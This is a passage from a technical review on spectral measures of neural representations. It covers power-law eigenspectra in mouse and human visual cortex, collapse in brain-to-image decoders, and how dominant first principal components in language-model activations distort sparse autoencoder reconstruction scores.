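Whether this makes the activity higher- or lower-dimensional depends on the measure. The participation ratio was 1.68 times as high as a 1/n law would give, but 75% of the variance fit in 357 components instead of 902. With 10,000 directions, the first ten hold about 30% of the variance under either a 1/n law or a broken law with slopes of 0.5 and 1.2. The first component alone holds about 10% under the 1/n law and 6% under the broken law. This more even start raises the participation ratio, while the steeper tail reduces the number of components needed to reach 75%.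 The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), calls the representation "substantially lower-dimensional".

The estimate of the tail slope is less certain than the estimate of the break. Under the broken power law, components beyond rank 100 hold about 36% of the variance but contribute less than 1% of the second moment and even less of higher moments. MEME's estimate of the tail therefore depends mostly on the total variance and the assumption that one power law continues to the end of the spectrum.

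The journal version also found that both classical models and deep networks predicted the leading components more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons. A model of the cortex can thus score higher simply because the researcher tests it on the leading components.

### Thousands of dimensions in human visual cortex

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked for a power law in functional MRI scans of eight people, who each saw up to about 10,000 natural images several times. The images come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains semantic clusters. The data include 12,000 to 18,000 voxels per person, which are the small volumes in which functional MRI measures activity.

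Gauthaman and colleagues required the variance to be reliable on new images as well as on repeats. They found pairs of matched directions in the first and second showings of seven eighths of the images, then measured the covariance along those directions on the remaining eighth. The expected covariance is zero for a direction with no reliable variance. Single high-rank directions were too noisy to measure, so they averaged neighbouring ranks in bins that widened with rank.

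Gauthaman and colleagues found that the reliable variance followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude of rank, with a slope of about 1.6. This variance was about ten times larger than any they got after shuffling the held-out images. They conclude that dimensionality is "ill-defined" in these data because any estimate will depend on the number of images and voxels. They acknowledge that another heavy-tailed curve, such as a lognormal, might also fit, and they leave open whether less varied images would give the same spectrum in human high-level visual cortex.

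Two people's responses could have the same spectrum but use unrelated dimensions, so Gauthaman and colleagues next compared people directly, using 766 images that everyone had seen at least twice. After learning a rotation that matched one person's responses to another's, they found shared variance over about two orders of magnitude of rank. When they matched brains by anatomy alone, they found only about ten shared dimensions.

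They argue that common methods detect only these leading dimensions. Their evidence comes from *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which compares two brains by checking whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both. The score hardly changed when they reduced one person's data to its first ten principal components.

This is because, with α = 1.6 over 10,000 directions, the first ten hold 82% of the variance and 99.8% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Measures that compare covariance matrices, such as centred kernel alignment, weight directions roughly by their squared eigenvalues, so two datasets that shared only PC1 could score above 0.999 in the earlier example.

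Gauthaman and colleagues extend the criticism to regression and linear classifiers, which goes further than the RSA result. Rescaling the input directions does not change the best predictions of an unregularised linear probe, so it can use a direction with little variance if it has enough data. Noise, small samples and penalties on large weights make those directions harder to use. The criticism applies more directly to scores based on explained variance, such as FVE.

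The power law may not hold everywhere in the visual system. In *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, Chorghay, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found it in most human visual areas but not in certain higher-order ones.

### Slopes in trained networks

Early studies of artificial networks tested whether α explains their sensitivity to tiny changes in an image. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) measured α in image classifiers using about 3,000 photographs. It was well below 1 in ordinary classifiers and slightly higher, but still well below 1, in those trained to resist adversarial changes. This order agrees with the smoothness theory, though even the robust networks were far from the bound.

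Studies of language models have found steeper spectra. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports slopes of about 1.2 to 1.3 for transformer activations, increasing with depth and decreasing during training. For comparison, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) calculates that a slope of 1.5 or more puts over 90% of the variance in the top tenth of the components. The slope also depends on which variation the researcher includes. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) fits class averages separately from the variation within each class. The within-class slopes vary more than those for the class averages, and some exceed 1.

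A power law need not reflect anything the network has learned. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) shows that data with a power-law spectrum keep a nearly power-law spectrum after passing through random layers. A linear random layer preserves the exponent, but the slope flattens slowly with depth in a stack of nonlinear random layers.

Word frequencies in text also follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives embedding spectra that take their slope from the token frequencies. In the simplest case, every token has its own unit vector, orthogonal to all the others. If the mean is not subtracted, the eigenvalues are then exactly the token frequencies. If those frequencies fall as 1/n, so does the spectrum, even though the model is only a lookup table.

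A counterpart to Stringer and colleagues' whitening control would be to sample text positions so that every token appears equally often, then refit α. If the slope changed a lot, token frequency would account for much of the original value.

### Does α predict performance?

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked α through the training of two families of open language models, OLMo and Pythia, using the last layer's activation at the final token of each text. The training loss fell almost steadily, while α both rose and fell. After the representations briefly collapsed onto a few directions early in training, the spectrum flattened and the effective rank grew two- to threefold. Later the spectrum steepened again.

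Across models, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, correlated positively with α. But accuracy improved during both the flattening phase, when α fell, and the steepening phase, when α rose. Both quantities also change over the course of training, which can produce a correlation without any direct link between them. Fine-tuning on example answers after pretraining flattened the spectrum again, improved performance on similar data, and made the models less robust on different data.

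Li and colleagues then removed components from the activations of six models:

| Change to the activations | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84–97% |
| Remove the top 10 components | 85–97% |
| Remove the top 50 components | 84–97% |
| Keep only the top 10 | 16–23% |
| Keep only the top 50 | 31–33% |

Removing the top components changed each model's accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. With only the top ten components, the models did no better than guessing among four answers. The directions that contribute most to FVE were thus neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. A reconstruction could have a high FVE and still lose the information the model needs.

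In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) found a relationship of the opposite sign when they used α to predict how fast language models learn. They trained small models with different batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes before each update), measured α early in training, and counted how many tokens each run needed to reach a target loss. A flatter tail predicted faster learning. The average rank correlation was 0.97 within families of 12-layer models and 0.95 for the larger ones, which had up to 3.57 billion parameters.

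Each correlation covers only a few batch sizes. With four runs, a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in 24, although the pattern recurred across many families. It also depended on where Liu and colleagues measured it. They fitted ranks 100–200 in the 12-layer models, 200–400 in the 36-layer models and 400–800 in the 48-layer models. In the 36-layer models, correlations in early and middle layers were weak or inconsistent in sign, and only the deepest stored layer gave reliable ones. Runs that reached the same loss with different batch sizes still had different spectra.

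The two results are compatible, since one concerns the tail early in training and the other the accuracy of models at various stages. Together they show that neither a steeper nor a flatter spectrum is always better. α is useful for predicting performance within a fixed set-up where someone has already checked how the two are related.

### The slope as a check on test data

Published values of α are hard to compare because the estimators differ so much:

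| Study | System | Method | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex | cvPCA, ranks 11–500 | 1.04 |
| Pospisil and Pillow | The same recordings | Moments, broken power law | 0.5, then 1.2 |
| Gauthaman and colleagues | Human visual cortex | Repeats and held-out images | 1.6 |
| Kong and colleagues | Image classifiers | Ordinary PCA, ranks 10–999 | Well below 1 |

Gauthaman and colleagues warn against comparing their slope with the one from mice. Different ways of splitting the data can bias estimates of α in opposite directions. In Pospisil and Pillow's simulations, cvPCA underestimated α, while *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* reports that splitting spontaneous activity into training and test timepoints inflated α. That study split the neurons into halves instead.

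Researchers often choose the range of ranks to fit by judgement. In *Power Laws in Empirical Eigenvalue Spectra*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of picking a straight-looking stretch by eye, which introduces uncontrolled bias. On the broken power law, a fit to the first ten ranks gives an exponent of 0.5, and a fit that starts at rank 11 gives 1.2. Each fit would look excellent when plotted over its own range.

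Small samples tend to make the measured spectrum steeper. The 2,000 noise activations in the earlier Marchenko–Pastur example have a true slope of zero, but their tenth eigenvalue is about 2.7 and their 500th about 0.84, which gives a slope of 0.3. With 100,000 activations the slope would be about 0.05. Two test sets of different sizes can therefore differ in α even if they come from the same text.

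As with the GPT-2-like spectrum earlier, a dominant PC1 barely changes the fitted slope, and has no effect on it if the fit excludes the top ranks. If PC1 of a 1/n spectrum over 1,000 directions grows until it holds 97% of the variance, the slope over ranks 10 to 999 stays at exactly 1, but the FVE of a one-component reconstruction rises from 13% to 97%. The slope α also doesn't depend on the amount of signal. In the brain scans, a frontal region had a slope similar to that of visual cortex but only about a tenth of the reliable variance.

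For these reasons, no value of α is enough to show that a test set has good coverage. It is more informative to compare spectra within one layer. A researcher can draw random samples of reference text, each with as many independent inputs as the test set, and plot all the spectra together from rank 1. If the test spectrum falls faster than those of the samples, the prompts are probably narrower than ordinary text, like the simpler stimuli shown to the mice. If the curves match, the test set spreads its variance as evenly as ordinary text does, but possibly along different directions, so the researcher still needs to measure coverage.

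## Moving brain decoders to unfamiliar images

Comparing spectra can show that a test set is narrower than ordinary data. A more direct check is to run a method on data that vary in other ways. Neuroscientists have done this for *image reconstruction*, in which a program takes a person's fMRI scan and tries to redraw the picture they were looking at.

In *Visual image reconstruction from brain activity via latent representation*, Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025) divide the usual image reconstruction program into two parts. A *translator*, often a linear regression, uses voxel responses to predict the activations that a vision or language model would compute for the picture. A *generator* turns these predicted activations into an image. The generator can learn from millions of pictures, but the translator needs pictures paired with brain scans, and such pairs are scarce.

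### The same methods on two datasets

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods known for realistic results, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. In training, the translator learns to predict the average CLIP vector of five human-written captions for each picture. At test time, it predicts that vector from the scan alone, along with a second vector that sets the rough layout. A text-to-image generator then draws a picture from the two vectors.

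For comparison, Shirakawa and colleagues ran an older method, iCNN. It predicts an image classifier's activations, then adjusts a picture until the classifier's activations for that picture match the prediction.

Both text-guided methods had originally succeeded on the Natural Scenes Dataset. The transfer test used a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose test categories do not appear in training.

| | Natural Scenes Dataset | Deeprecon |
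|---|---|---|
| Scans per person | About 30,000 | About 8,000 |
| Training images | 8,859 for the first participant | 1,200 photographs |
| Test images | Photographs of similar subjects | 50 photographs from new categories, 40 artificial shapes |

Deeprecon had no captions, so Shirakawa and colleagues paid crowd workers to write five for each training image. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, the text-guided methods captured the subject of most test images, and Brain-Diffuser also captured much of the layout. On Deeprecon, their reconstructions matched the originals far less well but still looked realistic, even when the person had seen a plain geometric shape. iCNN gave recognisable reconstructions on both datasets.

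Besides its different categories, Deeprecon has fewer scans, taken with a weaker scanner. The comparison used one participant from each dataset and relied largely on visual inspection of the pictures. Kamitani's laboratory also developed both Deeprecon and iCNN. But iCNN worked on both datasets, so poor scans alone cannot explain the failure. A further experiment used only the Natural Scenes Dataset, which removed the differences other than category.

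### About forty topics

Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the caption vectors of the Natural Scenes images with UMAP, which arranges vectors on a plane so that similar ones sit close together. The images formed about 40 clusters, most of which could be described in one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The test images fell into the same clusters as the training images. Using a separate measure of visual similarity, they also found training images that resembled the test images in layout as well as subject. The count of 40 is approximate because UMAP can exaggerate gaps between groups and they chose the number by eye.

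They then held out one cluster at a time. For scans of skiing pictures, for instance, they trained the translator without any skiing pictures. They trained a control translator on the same number of images, drawn from all the topics. They then tested whether the predicted vector lay closest to the average of the correct cluster.

When a cluster's images were left out of training, accuracy on that cluster always fell sharply, often to 0%. Random guessing would score 2.5%, so the translator was systematically placing unfamiliar images in familiar clusters. The participant, scanner and dataset were the same in both conditions, which makes this stronger evidence than the comparison with Deeprecon.

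The text-guided methods have a separate problem in their generators. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the true target vectors, which ruled out translator errors, the text-guided methods produced images with the right subject but a different appearance. iCNN's images were close to the originals. More varied training scans could therefore improve the text-guided translators but would not recover details that the generators lose.

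### Pictures from shuffled scans

StableDiffusionReconstruction's developers generated five pictures for each test image and published the one most similar to the original. Brain-Diffuser's developers did not select pictures this way.

Shirakawa and colleagues tested how much the selection helped by shuffling each voxel's values across the test images, as parallel analysis shuffles the values within each column of a table. This destroyed the link between scan and picture, but keeping the best of five still produced plausible matches.

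Such matches are easy to find when a generator has a small repertoire. If it drew one of 40 equally common topics at random each time, at least one of five attempts would have the right topic for 12% of test images, which is enough to fill a figure. The result from Shirakawa and colleagues therefore means that a few convincing pictures are very weak evidence of decoding. It doesn't mean that shuffled scans work as well as real ones, because they show selected examples and report no success rate.

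### Why predictions stay near the training images

Let X be a table of training scans, with one row per image, and let Y hold the corresponding target vectors. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights by an amount r, learns

W = (XᵀX + rI)⁻¹ XᵀY

For a new scan x, the prediction is

ŷ = Wᵀx = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

where yᵢ is the target vector of the ith training image and m = X(XᵀX + rI)⁻¹x. The new scan affects only the weights mᵢ. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of training targets, whatever the person was looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call the resulting confinement *output dimension collapse*.

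The algebra alone does not explain the pull towards clusters, because thousands of slightly different targets can span thousands of directions. As Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, point out, the practical limit comes from shrinkage. Suppose each scan is simply the target vector plus noise of variance s in every direction. With plenty of data and a negligible penalty, the regression multiplies the part of the target along the ith principal component by

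λᵢ / (λᵢ + s)

where λᵢ is the variance of the training targets along that component. Directions that separate the clusters have large variances and survive. Directions that vary only within clusters shrink towards zero.

Shirakawa and colleagues demonstrated the collapse with two clusters in 512 dimensions and a noise variance of 10. With their settings, the targets typically have a variance of about 50 along the line joining the two cluster centres and 0.02 in every other direction. If we ignore the random mixing of targets into simulated voxels, the regression keeps 83% of the signal along that line and 0.2% elsewhere. It would therefore place an image from a third cluster close to the line.

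They then varied the number of training clusters while keeping the number of training examples at 500,000. With few clusters, the translator always recognised familiar clusters but never new ones. With enough clusters, it recognised new ones just as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed to reach 50% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is encouraging because the number of examples needed to fill the space densely grows exponentially. However, the test is lenient, because a prediction passes if it correlates best with the new cluster's centre, even if it misses much of the target vector.

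In a 2008 experiment described by Kamitani and colleagues, a decoder trained on only 440 random patterns on a 10-by-10 grid could reconstruct letters and geometric shapes it had never seen. Random patterns vary independently in all 100 squares, so 440 of them cover every direction in the space of grids. Thousands of photographs on forty topics leave much more of the space of photographs untested.

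### Too few images, and sparse mappings

Predictions can collapse even without clusters. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, consider the case in which the target vector has more entries than there are training images. The n training targets then span at most n directions, and ridge regression can't predict anything outside them. The best it could do is the projection of the true target onto that span, ŷ_best. The error of any actual prediction splits into two parts:

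‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − ŷ_best‖² + ‖ŷ_best − y‖²

The second part depends only on the training and test images, so a researcher can calculate it before scanning anyone and change the images if it is too large.

Otsuka and colleagues did this for Deeprecon, using ridge regression to predict the classifier activations that iCNN uses. The unavoidable part made up 70% of the error for photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. It grew as they cut the training set from 1,200 images to 150, even when training and test images shared categories. The share could be lower for shapes because they lie closer to the training span or because the decoder makes larger errors within it.

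A sparse translator can make predictions that are not a single weighted sum of the training targets, because it selects a different set of voxels for each entry of the target vector and so weights the training images differently for each entry. This helps if each entry depends on only a few voxels and the translator can identify them, but choosing voxels at random does not help.

Otsuka and colleagues derive a formula for the expected error in a simplified model where the target's signal has variance 1 and its noise has standard deviation σ. The table shows the error this formula gives when there is one training image for every five dimensions and each entry depends on 8% of the voxels.

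| Noise (σ) | Ridge regression on all voxels | Ridge regression on exactly the right voxels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 25.99 | 25.91 |

When the noise is low, sparsity removes nearly all the error, but at σ = 5, unpredictable noise accounts for 25 units of the error, and even perfect voxel selection barely changes the total. Otsuka and colleagues estimate that current scans are roughly this noisy. On the real Deeprecon data, sparse regression reduced the error only modestly for classifier activations and not at all for CLIP vectors. Otsuka and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads each piece of information over many entries, which would make a sparse mapping a poor fit.

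### A high score for knowing the category

Many reconstruction studies report *pairwise identification*, which measures how often the prediction is more similar to the true picture than to another picture from the test set. Chance performance is 50%.

Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and a decoder knows a picture's category but nothing else about it. In a large test set, the other picture belongs to the same category with probability 1/k, and the decoder has to guess. Otherwise it always wins. Its expected accuracy is

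0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)

This is 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and 98.75% for forty. If the decoder tells different categories apart with probability q below 1, the second term is multiplied by q. If the categories differ in size, the sum of the squared category shares replaces 1/k, so the effective number of categories is their participation ratio.

Small test sets raise the score slightly. Zhang and colleagues work through a benchmark with 18 items in three sets of six. Only 5 of the other 17 items share a set with the correct item, so knowing the set alone gives a score of 85.3% if the comparison items come from all three sets.

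The same decoder looks much weaker on a harder test. Shirakawa and colleagues compared each predicted vector with the true one and with those of all 8,859 training images. If the training images were split equally among forty categories, about 221 would share the test picture's category, so a decoder that recovered only the category would succeed about 0.45% of the time. The CLIP predictions scored nearly 0%. Predictions of the classifier activations used by iCNN did moderately well at some layers.

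Pairwise identification also did not reveal the failure in the cluster hold-out experiment, because accuracy often stayed above 50% even when the translator never identified the right cluster. A translator trained without skiing photographs might still place one nearer to other outdoor sports than to a kitchen, and so get many comparisons right.

Above-chance scores can still reflect real information. In results compiled by Zhang and colleagues, human raters chose between two candidates, and Brain-Diffuser scored 72% on simple shapes that people had seen. It evidently extracts some information from scans of unfamiliar shapes, even if it can't draw them faithfully. MindEye2, a newer method, had a higher overall score than Brain-Diffuser when people saw the pictures (83% versus 80%) but a much lower one when they only imagined them (57% versus 74%), although the imagined set also included concepts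 that had no picture.

### Checks on the data and the decoder

Zhang and colleagues reviewed attempts to decode imagined pictures and proposed several checks that would apply equally to seen ones. One measures how much of the test set's variation lies within the directions of the training set. Let P project onto the leading principal components of the training targets, with enough components to hold 95% of their variance, and let ȳ be the training mean. Then

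κ = Σ ‖P(yⱼ − ȳ)‖² / Σ ‖yⱼ − ȳ‖²

summed over the test targets yⱼ. If κ is near 0.95 and only a few components were needed, the test set lies inside a narrow training set and says little about transfer. The calculation resembles coverage, but here a high value is the warning sign. It also includes any offset between the test data and the training mean, which coverage ignores.

The next check divides the participation ratio (PR) of the predicted vectors by the PR of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues call this quantity effective rank, but their formula is for PR. A ratio well below 1 indicates that the predictions are less varied than the images. A small test set can hide this by raising the ratio. If the actual PR is 20 for the predicted vectors and 200 for the true ones, the ratio is 0.1, but with 50 test images the measured PRs would be about 14 and 40, giving a ratio of 0.36. Noise has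 the opposite effect, because any regression that shrinks weak directions will lower the ratio, even without clusters.

*Mismatched-input controls* test whether the score depends on the scan at all. The researcher runs the trained decoder on a scan from the wrong trial, keeps everything else fixed, and measures how far the score drops:

Λ = score with the correct scan − score with a mismatched scan

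Λ depends on where the wrong scan comes from. The decoder that identifies only which of ten categories a picture belongs to scores 95% with the correct scans. Its score falls to about 50% with scans from randomly chosen other pictures, so Λ is about 45 points. With scans from other pictures in the same category, its score stays at 95% and Λ is zero. Only the second control shows that the decoder can't distinguish between pictures in the same category.

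These checks are proposals, and nobody has yet validated Λ on independent data. Zhang and colleagues looked for the checks in ten published studies and found that none reported κ or the PR ratio. One study fully reported a suitable mismatched-input control, and five partially reported one. Several of the studies predate the concerns behind the checks, so these results reflect reporting habits more than the quality of the work. Researchers could calculate κ and the PR ratio for old studies from the stimuli and saved predictions.

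### A long spectrum from few topics

The power law that Gauthaman and colleagues measured in human visual cortex also comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose pictures cover only about forty topics.

The two findings are compatible because the forty clusters are groups of caption vectors, and a caption leaves out most of what is visible. Two skiing photographs may have nearly the same caption but differ in colour, lighting and the position of the skier. If these differences change the brain's response in a repeatable way, they add dimensions to the response spectrum without adding topics.

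Differences between pictures in the same cluster must account for at least 8% of the variance, spread over thousands of directions. The average responses to forty clusters can vary along at most 39 directions, and in a power law with a slope of 1.6 over 10,000 directions, no set of 39 directions holds more than 92% of the variance.

Gauthaman and colleagues took their held-out images from the same collection, so most showed familiar topics. It is therefore unclear how much of the response to an unfamiliar topic would lie along the same dimensions. Holding out whole clusters of images, as Shirakawa and colleagues did for the translator, would test this directly.

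## Dominant directions in language-model activations

Brain decoders failed on new images because their training images covered few topics. In language models, a test can be easy even when the text is varied, because the first principal component (PC1) of the activations often accounts for most of their variance.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They call an activation *massive* if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. A short prompt produced at most four massive activations among roughly 40,000.

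In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations always occupied the same two of the 4,096 coordinates. They appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. GPT-2 had them only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations usually appeared abruptly in an early layer, kept nearly the same value through the middle layers and shrank in the last few.

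Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values left accuracy unchanged. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as bias terms, constants that a model adds regardless of its input.

These constants create variance because only a few tokens carry them. If a fraction q of tokens is displaced from the rest by a vector of length M, this adds a variance of q(1 − q)M² along one direction. The two largest values in LLaMA2-7B give an M of about 3,040, so if one token in 100 carries them, they add a variance of about 92,000. If each of the 4,096 coordinates otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the rest of the variance is only about 1,000. PC1 then accounts for 99% of the total variance and mostly reflects whether a token is an outlier.

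PC1's share should therefore fall in longer passages, where first tokens are rarer. Delisle and Tan scored one released SAE for Pythia-160M on Wikipedia text cut to different lengths:

| Tokens per passage | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

Each time the passage length quadruples, the ratio of PC1 variance to content variance falls roughly fourfold, as it would if every passage had the same number of outliers. Although every row uses the same SAE, cutting the text into short pieces raises its explained variance from 88% to 98%.

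### Splitting the error

Delisle and Tan studied ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries of the code, on five million activations from a middle layer of each model. They set k to 64 and used four times as many features as activation dimensions.

Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The error x − x̂ has one part along PC1 and another at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Dividing each part by the variance in the same directions gives

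FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost exactly, with less than 0.3% of their error lying along it. Dropping the first term leaves

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance. But the content FVU is about 0.00037/0.00112, or 33%, which is nearly 900 times the total FVU.

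| Model | PC1's share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has the best total FVU of these five SAEs but the worst content FVU. The Gemma SAE has the worst total FVU but the second-best content FVU.

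The approximation fails when an SAE reconstructs PC1 badly. The released Qwen Scope SAEs were trained without extremely long activations. When Delisle and Tan scored one of these SAEs on all tokens, its total FVU was 102%, and its content FVU was about 17,800%, far worse than a constant prediction. About half of the total error lay along PC1, so the formula would have overstated the content error about twofold. Removing the longest 0.8% of activations from the test data reduced the content FVU to 25%.

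Scores also depend on preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation to a common length before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, content FVU was 1.03 times total FVU on the rescaled activations and 10.9 times total FVU on the original ones. Reports therefore need to state which activations a score was computed on.

The same problem occurs in vision models. In DINOv2-base, PC1 held 96% of the variance, and SAEs had a total FVU of 1.3% but a content FVU of 34%. In a version of the model with *register tokens*, extra positions where it can store such values, PC1 held only 4% of the variance, and SAEs had a total FVU of 43% and a content FVU of 44%. Explained variance thus fell from 99% to 57%, mostly because this version lacked the dominant direction that was easy to reconstruct.

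### Comparing SAEs with principal components

Comparing an SAE with a principal-component baseline shows how much more content the SAE captures than a simple method would. Delisle and Tan gave each method 64 coefficients. One baseline always used the 64 components after PC1. An adaptive baseline picked the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token.

| Model | Content FVU, next 64 components | Content FVU, adaptive choice | Content FVU, SAE |
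|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

The SAEs beat both baselines in all nine models tested. The gap is even harder to see from total variance in Qwen than in GPT-2, because PC1 and the next 64 components together explain about 99.93% of Qwen's variance and the SAE explains 99.96%.

Part of the SAE's advantage comes from using different directions for each token. In GPT-2, selecting principal components separately for each token closes 18 percentage points of the 40-point gap. The SAE also has four times as many directions to select from as there are principal components. A researcher needs a baseline with frozen random features to find out whether the SAE's learned directions are better than random ones.

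### Dropping the first token

Massive activations often occur at the first token, so the simplest remedy is to exclude that token and recompute PC1. In Delisle and Tan's tests, this cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, and in Pythia-1.4B it fell only from 96% to 92%.

Dropping the first token can also fail as a remedy within one model. When the marker that Llama's software normally adds at the start of the text was switched off, dropping the first token left PC1 with 91% of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan reduced PC1's share from 77% to 67% by excluding the first position, and to 15% by also excluding all special tokens. Researchers who exclude tokens therefore have to measure PC1's remaining share.

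### Training with PC1 removed

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy that works wherever the outliers sit:

1. Find PC1 from the training activations.
2. Subtract the mean and the PC1 component from each activation, and train the SAE on what remains.
3. Add both back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model.

This reduced content error in every model tested, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the others. The standard SAEs had been using their features to represent PC1. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1 in the three models examined. Qwen's SAE also used about 27 such features at ordinary tokens, compared with three in GPT-2, which may explain why Qwen's error fell so much.

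The new method stores PC1 as a 65th coefficient. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 features to keep the total at 64, Qwen kept 99% of its gain and three other models kept 68–80%.

PC1 also affects which features look important. TopK SAEs don't penalize the size of the code's entries, so many different combinations of features can add up to PC1, and each training run finds a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In the affected models, 4–40% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 73–99.5% after PC1 removal.

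The change shifted the average accuracy of probes that classify text from 20 SAE features by less than one percentage point over four tasks. Probes on the full activations did equally well with and without PC1. Probes on PC1 alone reached 38–40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for uniform guessing. PC1, the direction that dominates reconstruction scores, is therefore nearly useless for these tasks.

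### Attention outputs and unused features

Removing PC1 deals with one direction that has too much variance, but some parts of a language model have many directions with very little variance. In *attention*, several parallel units called heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current token. The layer adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running total that passes from layer to layer. A feed-forward block, or MLP, also adds its output to the residual stream.

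In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, using ten million activations for each. The effective rank was generally about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. The researchers excluded activations of extreme length and also normalised the singular values, so 60% is a high estimate.

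The matrix that combines the heads explains part of the difference. If Z holds the joined outputs of the heads and W_O is the matrix, the attention output is O = ZW_O. Along a unit direction e,

Var(Oe) = ‖W_O e‖² · Var(Zu)

where u is W_O e scaled to length one. Directions that W_O shrinks have little variance in the output even if the heads vary a lot. Wang and colleagues found that W_O made the spectrum considerably steeper.

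They also linked low rank to *dead features*, which never became active over ten million tokens. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Each SAE has 32,768 features, 64 of which are active at a time.

| Layer | Effective rank, attention output | Dead features | Effective rank, residual stream | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
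| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

The association between rank and dead features is strong across components but weak across layers. For example, attention at layer 23 has a higher rank than at layer 15 but slightly more dead features.

Wang and colleagues got better evidence by changing how SAE features are initialized. Features normally start as random directions, many of which point largely into parts of the space where attention outputs barely vary. The intervention instead started them within the span of the leading 768 components. In an SAE with 50 active features, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 to four, while starting them in a random subspace gave worse results. Wang and colleagues still consider the causal mechanism unresolved. Reconstruction error fell by only about 5%, so the number of dead features is a poor guide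 to reconstruction quality.

### Whitened scores

*Whitening* gives every direction equal weight. It expresses an activation in terms of its principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have a variance of one. Let FVUᵢ be the unexplained fraction along component i, and pᵢ that component's share of the variance. The three scores are then different averages of the same quantities:

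total FVU = Σ pᵢ FVUᵢ
content FVU = Σ pᵢ FVUᵢ / (1 − p₁), summed from i = 2
whitened FVU = (1/d) Σ FVUᵢ

If a reconstruction keeps k of d principal components, the fraction of whitened variance it explains is always k/d, no matter how unevenly the original variance is spread across components. In GPT-2, the first 65 principal components explain about 98% of the total variance, 46% of the content variance and 8.5% of the whitened variance.

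Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, used whitening to train SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They tested both TopK SAEs and the basic ReLU kind:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 81% | 77% | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 76% | 81% | 75% | 81% |

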